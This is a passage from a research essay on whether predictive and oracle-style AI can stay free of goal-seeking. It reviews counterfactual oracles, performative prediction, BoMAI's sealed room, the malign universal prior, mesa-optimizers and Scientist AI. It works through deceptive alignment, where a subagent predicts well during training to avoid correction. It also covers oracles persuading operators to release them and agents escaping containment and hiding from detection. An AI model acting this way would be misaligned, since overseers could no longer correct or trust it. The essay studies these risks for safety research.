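In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should ignore later rewards and defect. It almost always defected when trained without an outer procedure, but it often cooperated with population-based training. Larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying made cooperation more common.

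Q-learning, a different learning method, failed even without an outer procedure. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In three of five runs, with the discount factor still at 0, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it often cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher whatever it did next. Because the agent couldn't see its previous move, it attributed the higher rewards to its present move. This is the umbrella error, with the previous move in place of the clouds. It made an agent meant to be short-sighted behave as though it cared about the future.

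Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and copying after every 10 steps. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Only learners with an accuracy above 60% caused the extra change. Less accurate learners caused less change than learners with ordinary training.

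Because the researchers designed the news service so that recommendations would change its users, the experiment can't show how much real services change theirs. It does show that two systems with the same measure of accuracy can differ greatly in how much they change people, depending on how the designers train and select them. The same could happen with a learning stage if an outer procedure tuned its search by how well earlier reports worked out.

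Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the news service.

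### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a way to let an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, learn from future outcomes without rewarding it for influencing them. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores the answer once the outcome is known. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read its answer.

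The oracle's reward can be written as R = I × S(F, o), where o is its answer, F is the quantity it had to predict, and S is a score that is highest on average for an accurate prediction. I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore gains nothing from a self-fulfilling answer or one that helps it escape, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* confirms this with diagrams in which no arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when the system scores it.

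Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did read them, each company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 and was forecast to earn 6 therefore earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read. For the latter, the average squared error should level off at about 19, since each company earns 30% more than forecast.

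The forecast for that company would have to be 10.5 to be correct after publication, and publishing it would raise the profit by 75%. The method gives the oracle no reason to cause that increase, but the drawback is that users get an answer about a world in which they never received one. The more people depend on the oracle, the less that world may resemble theirs. If a government waits for a forecast before it acts, a forecast that assumes nobody will read it may correctly predict that the government will do nothing.

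The method also learns slowly, because only erased answers provide feedback. If erasures occur once in a hundred questions, the oracle needs about a hundred times as many questions for the same amount of training. The method also requires that users not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which restores the influence the design was meant to exclude.

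Two later proposals aim at a similar target without hiding answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for its calculations. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a predictor of what would happen if nobody had deployed the system. This approach wastes no answers, but the designers must trust a model of the undisturbed world instead of observing it.

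Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative is a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example, a yes-or-no oracle could make only the two announcements that an optimising forecaster would choose anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this design works worst on questions where answering can make an unlikely outcome likely.

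### Scoring rules for forecasts that people read

Another approach is to publish the forecasts and look for a score that rewards honesty even when they influence the outcome. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster does best by reporting its true beliefs, provided the report can't affect the outcome. Squared error is proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what happens when the report can affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs once the forecast is public, as 0.5 does in the bank example.

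"Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules" proves that when a forecast can affect the outcome, no strictly proper scoring rule always makes the honest forecast optimal, even where only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the optimal forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme. Squared error can give the forecaster no reason to prefer the honest forecast. If announcing p makes the event's probability 0.25 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.5, but every announcement from 0 to 1 has an expected error of exactly 0.25.

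Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes to see how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random ways for forecasts to influence outcomes and found the optimal forecast in 948 of them, abandoning the rest after two minutes. The distance between the optimal forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy settings, but the results suggest that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed examples.

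For events with only two outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the event can choose a better scoring rule, which makes the optimal forecast as close to honest as they like. However, such a rule makes accuracy matter much more at some probabilities than at others. For an influence as strong as in the bank example and an error of at most one percentage point, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct makes accuracy at probabilities near two-thirds about 12,000 times as important as at probabilities near one-half. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

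An honest forecaster also has a choice when several different forecasts would each come true if published. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once announced. Under their special scoring rule, the forecaster prefers whichever of 10% and 90% scores better, and that choice determines whether the bank will probably survive or fail.

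They therefore suggest methods, such as repeated refitting, that hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast. Such methods remove the incentive to choose between honest forecasts for the sake of a higher score. But for their bank, refitting from a first guess of 50% leads to 10%, while refitting from 70% leads to 90%, so the first guess decides the bank's future even though nobody chose it for that purpose. The designers still have to ask where the process will settle before they publish anything.

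Competition between forecasters may reduce their incentive to make events easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores several forecasters against one another in a zero-sum contest, where one can gain only what the others lose. If making an event easier to predict helps every forecaster equally, it improves nobody's position. An earlier result showed that a decision-maker can't reliably choose the best action using predictions of what would follow from each option. The paper shows that competition can overcome this problem. A forecaster that knew much more than its rivals could still gain from events that only it could foresee, so the contest seems safest between forecasters with the same information.

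### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that does choose actions but whose setup is meant to make the outside world irrelevant to its reward. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI plans only for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

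BoMAI can affect the outside world only after it has received all its rewards for the episode, so taking over more computers outside the room would come too late to increase them. In the causal diagram, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it tries to maximise. This is a firmer limit than a low discount factor, which only makes distant rewards count for less.

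But the agent acts on a model it has learned, and that model may contain a path that the true diagram lacks. Cohen and colleagues consider a model in which reward depends on the contents of a memory cell instead of on what the operator typed. This model and the correct one fit the record equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent using the wrong model might trick the operator into starting something after the episode that would alter the cell. They conclude that good features of a diagram don't by themselves guarantee good behaviour.

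Cohen and colleagues propose a prior that penalises models for the memory they use to simulate events during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is one-half, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight it would have without them. They expect that tracking both the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone, so a strong penalty should eliminate models in which outside events affect the current rewards.

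"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that its agent, BoMAI, eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The result depends on an assumption about memory, for which the paper offers limited evidence. Among better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of AI tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem does not specify how long BoMAI takes to reach this point, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. BoMAI would require far too much computation to build.

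BoMAI gets data without experimenting freely by having a human mentor choose the actions for an episode when it expects to learn enough from exploring. The mentor intervenes less often over time, and the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Hibbard's surrogates also act in place of the learner, but BoMAI itself determines when to hand over control.

Sealing the room doesn't ensure that BoMAI's answers are true. BoMAI has a reason to convince the operator, who may reward a plausible error. It can also lose reward by giving advice that makes the operator leave, such as going to hospital immediately, because leaving ends the episode, even if that advice is the right answer to a medical question. A sealed room also couldn't supply the record that Hibbard wants, because his learning stage has to observe people dealing with one another and with the outside world.

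## Whether the search for a model can itself contain an agent

Even if the designers ensure that the learning stage can't change its recorded data, the stage still has to find a good program. It can't try every program, so some procedure must decide which ones to try and how long to spend on each. Hibbard's argument from definition doesn't cover these choices or what the candidate programs contain.

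Researchers have described several ways unintended instrumental actions could return to the model-learning stage. A procedure that chooses what to think about might seek resources to think better. A program that fits the record might contain reasoners that later bias its predictions. Or training might produce a subagent that predicts well only so that training will not change it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to all of these arguments. They defend systems trained to predict what a human would do. Their first argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. This applies only to systems that imitate humans, so it doesn't cover Hibbard's learning stage, which has to model everything in the record, including companies, governments and machines. But most of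 Cohen and Hutter's later arguments concern processes that might form inside any predictor.

### Choosing what to think about

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) responds to an idea he says people keep reinventing, that an AI built only to answer questions needs no goals. He replies that the AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan how to acquire knowledge, work out what its data mean and pick an answer from all the possible ones. It will derive subgoals from the goal of answering questions, such as finding efficient methods, improving its own code and getting more information. He doesn't mind if people quibble about the word "goal", but he argues that good answers are a tiny target in a huge space of possible outputs, so something powerful must be aiming at them.

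Cohen and Hutter call this the Attention Director Argument and explain how it would lead to disaster. They argue that whatever directs the predictor's attention has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining complete control over humanity and its resources, and the attention director will recognise this and try to gain that control.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Shane proposed a more passive machine. It would take in data, update a huge probability distribution and halt, and people would then inspect the distribution. He compared it to a very fancy version of the file-compression program GZIP. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that this machine searched through arbitrary programs and found one that predicted far better than standard methods. The program might do so well because it contained a self-improving AI, or because it had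 broken into other computers and was using them.

Shane conceded that running arbitrary code could be a problem. He had in mind something closer to context tree weighting, a fixed method that predicts each symbol from the ones just before it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, and Shane guessed that in its plain form it couldn't. A narrow class of programs leaves little room for an agent, but it may be too weak for Hibbard's learning stage, which is supposed to model human society, a harder task than inferring Newton's laws.

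Another commenter objected that a system can do one specific thing without having a goal that keeps it to that thing. A toaster, for example, makes toast because it can't do anything else. An outside observer may not be able to distinguish such a system from a general problem-solver whose goal is to make toast. A search that runs through a fixed list resembles the toaster, but the comparison is harder to apply to a search that works out for itself how best to use its time.

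### A choice that changes only the computation

Cohen and Hutter point out that seeking control makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas a prediction is usually due very soon. As in the deadline example, taking over a second machine is worthwhile only if enough time remains to use it. A learning stage with a year to search has much more time to gain control and use it than a predictor with a second to produce its next answer.

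Their main reply concerns what the attention director, which they call a subagent, would have to believe. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do. In their Model N, a choice affects only the calculation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the subagent takes Model M seriously.

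Models M and N fit the past equally well. Engineers go to great lengths to make computers do only what their programs specify, so the subagent's earlier choices have had no visible effect outside the calculation before it finished. Anything that happens after the prediction comes out doesn't matter to a subagent that cares only about that prediction's accuracy. Model N is simpler, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that the subagent won't think of its choices as affecting the outside world and will have no reason to look for ways to affect it.

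Cohen and Hutter argue that the subagent's knowledge of Earth doesn't already give it Model M. The subagent must know a great deal about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer that it runs on. But a model for making decisions must predict what would follow from choices that the subagent doesn't make, whereas a description of Earth includes only the choices it does make. The laws of physics don't determine where a hypothetical choice should enter the description either, so the subagent needs an extra rule, such as one that sets certain memory cells in a certain machine to match the choice it is considering.

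Suppose this rule takes 20 bits. If each bit halves a model's weight, Model M has about a millionth of the weight of Model N, and this ratio stays the same however long the record becomes. Suppose also that the subagent expects an accuracy of 0.9, and that according to Model M it could reach 1 by taking over another machine. The expected gain is a millionth of 0.1, or one ten-millionth, so the subagent would give up at most that much accuracy to try. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the gain Model M predicts can never be large enough to make up for the model's low weight.

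If Model N gives two choices exactly the same score, though, a subagent that averages over both models will still pick the one that scores higher under Model M. Cohen and Hutter also don't estimate how long the extra rule would be. A predictor that has read detailed documentation of its own hardware might need only a few bits to identify the machine.

A more practical weakness is that the past evidence may already show that the search procedure's choices affect its hardware. Programs on shared computers can often request more processors, and the procedure may have found better models after doing so. It doesn't need a model of Earth to learn from this, since a pattern in the scores is enough, as in Fallenstein's example of the agent that upgrades. Designers can protect Cohen and Hutter's premise by fixing the stage's hardware and running time in advance and giving it no means of requesting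 more.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that an unintended effect on the outside world is unlikely to first happen by accident, because computers are robust under normal activity. This is convincing for a single well-tested program, but less so for a search that runs millions of arbitrary ones, such as the search in which a 14-bit program overwrites its own score. The programs in Yudkowsky's reply to Shane are similar. A program that has broken into other computers can win the search without representing anything about the outside world, so comparing Model N with Model M doesn't help. The designers have to isolate the candidates from the network and from one another.

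Isolation cannot remove every physical effect of a computation. Yudkowsky notes that all computation moves electrons, so an AI told to have no effect on the outside world could never comply. As with the heat from scoring each program, such effects matter less if the search doesn't favour the programs that produce them.

### Worlds inside a program

Even a search that makes no choices could return a program with agents in it. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2016 blog post on the "universal prior", which gives some weight to every possible program and more weight to shorter ones. Hibbard's formula uses a related prior that is computable. Cohen (2021) replies to the post in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and Christiano defends it at length in the comments.

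Christiano's example is a predictor that receives data from a camera. A program that predicts the data by modelling how it is produced must describe the laws of physics, how the camera works and where the camera is in the universe. He expects this to take a lot of bits. But a very short program might set up a universe with simple laws and run it for an enormous time, and intelligent beings might evolve there.

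These beings might work out that a short program could generate their universe. Anyone who predicts with the universal prior would then give weight to what the beings' universe contains. If people elsewhere base important decisions on such predictions, the beings could influence those people. They would first reproduce the data that the people had probably observed, so that the program containing the beings fitted that data. Then, at a critical moment, they would produce a false prediction that served their purposes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a compact version of the same argument; the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior.

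Adding an instruction to an honest program could make it predict falsely on one particular day, without any beings in it. Picking out one day in the next thousand takes about 10 bits, so under Hibbard's 2012 prior the altered program scores about a millionth as much as the honest one. A program with beings in it doesn't have to specify the day, because the beings choose it. Christiano thinks such a program might even be shorter than the honest one.

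Hibbard's proof would still hold if this happened, but the program's users would be relying on predictions chosen by agents with their own aims.

Cohen and Hutter accept that there are programs containing beings who try to influence predictions, but expect these programs to have very little weight. To reproduce somebody's data, the beings must pick from some collection of worlds in which predictions matter and can be exploited. A program that picked from the same collection directly would fit the data just as well, without having to specify that beings evolve, learn how to influence predictions and decide to do it. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings must also pick the right camera from all the possibilities, so including them doesn't save the information needed to locate it.

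They call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him false experiences. They argue that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. The argument shows how strange the conclusion is, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks we may be living in a simulation.

In the 2021 debate, Cohen estimated how many bits each part of the story would take. He gave ranges that he thought had a 50% chance of containing his new estimate if he spent an hour thinking about it.

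| What the program has to specify | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The beings guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later mislead the predictor | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the program with beings | 96 | |
| A program that picks important data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

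If each bit halves a program's weight, the 66-bit difference makes the direct program about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as probable. But the low ends of the five ranges for the beings add up to only 47 bits, well below the high end for the direct program, so Cohen's own figures don't show which is more probable.

Christiano thought that Cohen was comparing the wrong programs. A program could scan many possible worlds for deliberately produced signals, instead of waiting for beings to emerge and guess correctly. He thought this scan was extremely likely to be easier to specify than a scan for important predictions. Cohen's first impression was that the two scans were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Cohen also cut his estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which reduced the overall difference to 51 bits.

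They also disagreed about whether the beings could know how their program turns their world into output. Cohen argued that they can't, because for every program that writes a 1 under some condition, an equally probable one writes a 0. Christiano replied that this uncertainty halves the weight of the honest program too, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The beings could also signal in many ways at once and make their signals easy to read, whereas cameras aren't designed to make their data easy for a program that simulates the universe to read.

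Cohen and Hutter's reply is most convincing if a short program can describe "data that matter to somebody". This isn't obvious, because the shortest way to describe a complicated thing is often to describe the process that produces it. The rules of chess, for example, take far less space than a list of the positions that can occur. Similarly, the shortest way to describe what evolved beings find important might be to describe a universe in which they evolve. Cohen said the disagreement depended on this question. Neither he nor Christiano wrote out either program, so the figures remain guesses.

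A time limit also defends a real learning stage, because short programs can take a very long time to run. Simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would exceed any realistic limit. BoMAI's penalty on memory would also count against such a program. However, both measures might exclude accurate models of our world that need a lot of computation.

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how beings inside a computable program could predict the behaviour of people who use the prior. For the argument to work, understanding the prior well enough to influence it must require much less computing power than using it. A reply to that essay says that such gaps are very common, since different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency. Christiano imagines a predictor that reasons abstractly about the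 universal prior, without running all the programs, and takes into account what the beings would do. A time limit on candidate programs wouldn't by itself prevent that kind of reasoning.

### How training could produce a subagent

Most practical systems use gradient training instead of searching through a list of programs. Training starts with a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the network's errors. The result is a program that nobody wrote and that may be hard to understand. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider whether this program might itself search for good outputs by its own criterion. They call such a program a "mesa-optimizer" and compare it to humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but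 who sometimes decide not to have children.

They expect training to favour an internal search when a system faces many different situations. In their simplified model, training can provide P bits of optimisation, which it has to spread over N situations that each need a different policy. It can instead spend f(x) bits on building a program that does x bits of searching for itself in each situation. The best amount of internal search is then

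x\* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search takes 10 bits to build. With five situations, each gets 200 bits if training builds no internal search, but only 190 if it builds a 10-bit search, including the 10 bits from the search itself. With 100 situations, the same search raises the total for each from 10 bits to 19. The researchers acknowledge that this model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions.

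A preference for short programs also makes a subagent more likely. The directions through one long maze may take more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a length penalty can favour the method even if training includes only one maze. A lookup table, by contrast, never contains a subagent. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting people may require reasoning about goals and plans, and that a system could reuse this ability to make its own plans.

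These points all count against Hibbard's design. His learning stage needs a varied record of human behaviour, and it penalises a model's length but not its running time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage internal search, because it favours doing more of the work in advance.

David Krueger (2019) similarly argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because human decisions come from planning, a system that imitates them well should learn some approximation of a planner. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside a predictor isn't necessarily planning anything for the predictor. A planner needs to be given a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects. To predict a businesswoman's actions, the system might work out which emails she would send to get a computer built, but doing so doesn't send the emails.

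Cohen and Hutter mention one exception. If the planner's possible actions consisted of writing values into the memory cells that hold its output, calculating a plan would also carry it out. They argue that predicting a human never requires this kind of planning.

### A subagent that predicts well in order to be kept

Suppose training produces a subagent with its own criterion. Training would normally correct the subagent whenever this criterion led to bad predictions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable subagent might avoid correction by making good predictions until training was over, which they call "deceptive alignment". For this to happen, the subagent must care about what happens after the next change to its parameters, know that training is selecting it for something, and expect the threat of modification to end.

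In one example, a robot moves around a small grid for five episodes, two in training and three in use. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, training changes its goal, and it never goes to B again. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can then go to B in all three episodes of use.

As in the switch example, the choice depends on the discount factor γ. Going to B immediately is worth 1, and waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. If γ is 0.9 per episode, waiting is worth 2.20. If γ is below about 0.68, the robot does better by going to B immediately, and training corrects it.

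Removing the clues that distinguish training from use doesn't fully solve the problem. If the robot can't tell which episode it is in, always going to B gets it there once, while tossing a coin each time gets it there 1.125 times on average. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a subagent might take such gambles even if it never learned when training had ended.

Cohen and Hutter object that this example concerns an agent trained by reward and doesn't show that the same would happen to a predictor. They also doubt that a predictor's subagent would care about later episodes. Training keeps a subagent only if it helps the network make accurate predictions now. To do that, the subagent needs to understand the current calculation, but it doesn't need to see itself as part of a world that continues after the next parameter update. It also doesn't need to identify itself with a particular computer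 or with the network's later versions.

Hubinger and colleagues do explain how a subagent might learn about its situation. For example, a network that forecasts technology shares might receive data about AI research and infer how people had trained the network. But a subagent could know all this and still care only about the current prediction. Cohen and Hutter's reply is strongest here, because knowing about the future gives a subagent no reason to value it.

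Cohen and Hutter's argument is weaker if training rewards a network for its effects on later predictions, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Designers who rely on the argument therefore have to rule out such training procedures. They should also be wary of memory that persists from one prediction to the next.

### Whether training wears the subagent away

Cohen and Hutter's other reply applies even to a subagent that cares about the future. To predict as well as an honest network, the deceptive one must contain a part that calculates what a human would do, which they call the "subimitator". During training, the subagent's only useful job is to make sure the subimitator runs and to approve its output. They say a constant "yes" could certainly do that job, so they expect training to replace the subagent with something simpler or to put its parameters to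 better use.

Hubinger and colleagues start from almost the same observation and reach the opposite conclusion. Once a subagent always produces the behaviour that training rewards, its own criterion no longer affects the network's output. Training therefore does little to change that criterion, which "crystallizes" and persists except for changes caused by random drift or by any pressure towards shorter or faster programs.

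The disagreement is partly about how gradient training treats parameters that no longer make a difference. Suppose the subagent's approval is controlled by a gradual switch, a standard S-shaped function of some internal signal. When the signal is 0, the switch is half on, and raising the signal by 0.1 turns it up by about 0.025. When the signal is 10, the switch is 99.995% on, and the same change has about 5,500 times less effect. Gradient training adjusts a parameter according to its effect on the error, so it would barely change the parameters that determine the signal once the switch was nearly fully on. In that case, Cohen and Hutter are too quick to assume that the changes will degrade the subagent.

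Other parts of training could still weaken the switch. Many methods shrink all parameters slightly at every step to discourage unnecessary complexity. If each step removes 0.01%, a parameter that nothing else maintains falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.005% after 100,000. Once the switch began to fail, training would correct the failure, but a constant "yes" would be enough to do that. This supports Cohen and Hutter's prediction, though it depends more on the shrinking than on the corrections they emphasise.

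The subagent would be harder to remove if it shared parameters with the subimitator. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings. If its designers stop training it on audio, further training on pictures will gradually weaken its ability to recognise artists. Cohen and Hutter expect a subagent's separate abilities to fade in the same way.

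But a subagent may share most of its abilities with the subimitator. The subagent needs to understand people and make plans, and the subimitator needs much the same abilities to predict people who plan. Training would therefore preserve most of what the subagent uses. Only the subagent's criterion and its means of acting on it would be separate, and these might take up very little of the network.

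Hubinger and colleagues say that a subagent might also try to resist changes, for instance by making its performance collapse whenever training altered its criterion. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it could. They argue that if its only acceptable choice is to approve the subimitator's output, it has almost no way to steer a change that affects a huge number of parameters at once. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. Hubinger and colleagues are also tentative, and in 2019 they thought that no existing system contained a dangerous subagent of this kind.

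### How the method of search changes the danger

The arguments don't apply equally to every kind of learning stage.

| Method | Seeking resources to think better | Reasoners inside a program | Predicting well in order to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive scoring in a fixed order | Not in the search itself | Possible if such a program has the highest score | Possible only as a program that fits the record and misleads later |
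| Exact averaging over all programs | Not in the averaging itself | Possible in proportion to the programs' combined weight | The same, in proportion to combined weight |
| Gradient training | Possible if the network learns to direct its own computation | Unlikely by direct simulation, because running a universe costs too much | Possible |

An exhaustive search never modifies a candidate, so a subagent in one of the programs has no changes to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues note that the threat to the subagent could instead be that the search never selects it. That threat ends once the search picks the program containing the subagent. Cohen and Hutter's argument about wearing away doesn't apply either, because an exhaustive search doesn't wear programs down. The danger depends entirely on whether a misleading program can score higher than an honest one.

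Averaging changes how much harm a misleading program can do. Suppose an honest program has 60% of the weight and estimates a 1% chance that a bank will fail, while a misleading program has the other 40% and estimates a 99% chance. A stage that reports only the estimate of the program with the most weight will report 1%, while the weighted average is about 40%. If the weights are swapped, the first method gives 99% and the average is about 60%.

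Averaging also lets many low-weight programs jointly outweigh a high-weight one. If there are 1,000 misleading programs, each with a hundredth of the honest program's weight, an exhaustive search won't select any of them. But together they have ten times the honest program's weight and account for 91% of the average. A designer who compares only the best honest program with the best misleading one could miss this.

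One way to limit the damage is to ask a person when the leading programs disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can become under the imitator. The imitator also asks for help less and less often.

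In the bank example, a cautious predictor could give each outcome the lower of the two programs' probabilities for it. Failure and survival would each get 1%, leaving a 98% chance of asking somebody. But Hibbard's learning stage works from a finished record, with nobody to ask. Letting it question people would raise the same problem as letting it choose its own experiments.

A small chance of bad behaviour can also matter when another system uses the predictor. Designers often restrain a reward-seeking agent by penalising it for departing from the behaviour of a trusted predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably restrain an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of trusted behaviour. Under the usual measure, always taking an action to which the predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance is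 a departure of only about 20 bits. Sampling from the predictor will hardly ever produce that action, but an agent will take it every time if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

With gradient training, designers can't inspect a list of candidate models or compare their lengths, but they can fix the network's computing resources, penalise running time and avoid choosing between versions based on their performance after release. To go further, they need a reason to believe that training won't favour a subagent, which is why Bengio and colleagues place their conditions on the training process.

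## A present-day design: Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed a design called Scientist AI in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and the conditions they place on training are part of their case for it. It is designed to explain observations and answer questions, leaving action to people or other software. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop AI of this kind, and donors gave it $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

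The proposal divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. According to the proposal, an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and is supposed to have no goals. A system counts as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers artificially gave one class double weight.

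### Theories first, answers second

The 2025 design has two components, both neural networks. The first, the world model, generates theories about what causes what, written in ordinary or formal language. Training pushes it to generate each theory with a probability proportional to the theory's prior weight times the probability the theory gives the data. Hibbard multiplies the same two factors to score a program. In the coin example with ten observations and the 2012 prior, a perfectly trained world model would propose the fair coin 70% of the time and the biased coin 30%. The suggested training method, generative flow networks, teaches a network to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. It needs only relative scores, so it avoids adding up the scores of all possible theories.

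The second component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaged over the theories. This can be hard even when the theory is simple. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 10%, and either one wets the grass. To find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, we have to consider every combination of causes. Two causes have only four combinations, and the answer is 0.2/0.28, or 71%. Thirty causes have about a billion, so the network has to learn a shortcut.

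Scientist AI can learn from artificial examples drawn from its world model. The proposal's analogy is Go, whose rules fit on one page of code although playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. Similarly, Scientist AI should need real data mainly to identify good theories. After that, more computing power should be enough to improve its answers.

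The amount of computation a theory requires also affects whether it is kept. The inference machine may itself have to estimate how well a theory fits the data, and it will do this badly if the theory takes too much computation to use. The proposal gives this as a reason why a Scientist AI would use chemistry as well as quantum physics. Hibbard's criterion does not take running time into account, so it does not favour theories that need less computation.

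### Separating claims from facts

By 2026, the design had changed. Bengio and colleagues describe a "Predictor", which estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context, and an "Explainer", which proposes other statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor also estimates how likely each of these is. It can answer immediately or average over several sets of proposed statements.

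If most web pages about a food supplement come from its sellers, a language model that continues such text will probably praise the supplement. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to change the data too, using software to rewrite each source as a record of who said what and when. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations for the record that the claim is true.

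Suppose the supplement has a 20% chance of working, and its seller is 95% likely to advertise it whether or not it works. Seeing the advertisement then leaves the chance at 20%. A favourable trial report that was 80% likely to appear if the supplement works and 10% likely if it doesn't would raise the chance to 67%. A user who asks what the seller would say should get a different answer from one who asks whether the supplement works. Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

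Bengio and colleagues also rule out starting from an existing language model, which may have learned human drives by imitation. The 2025 proposal included a short-term plan to fine-tune such a model as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. They say that experiments with fine-tuned models could still provide evidence about the approach, but that a prototype built this way wouldn't meet the conditions of their safety argument.

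### Why influence should not pay

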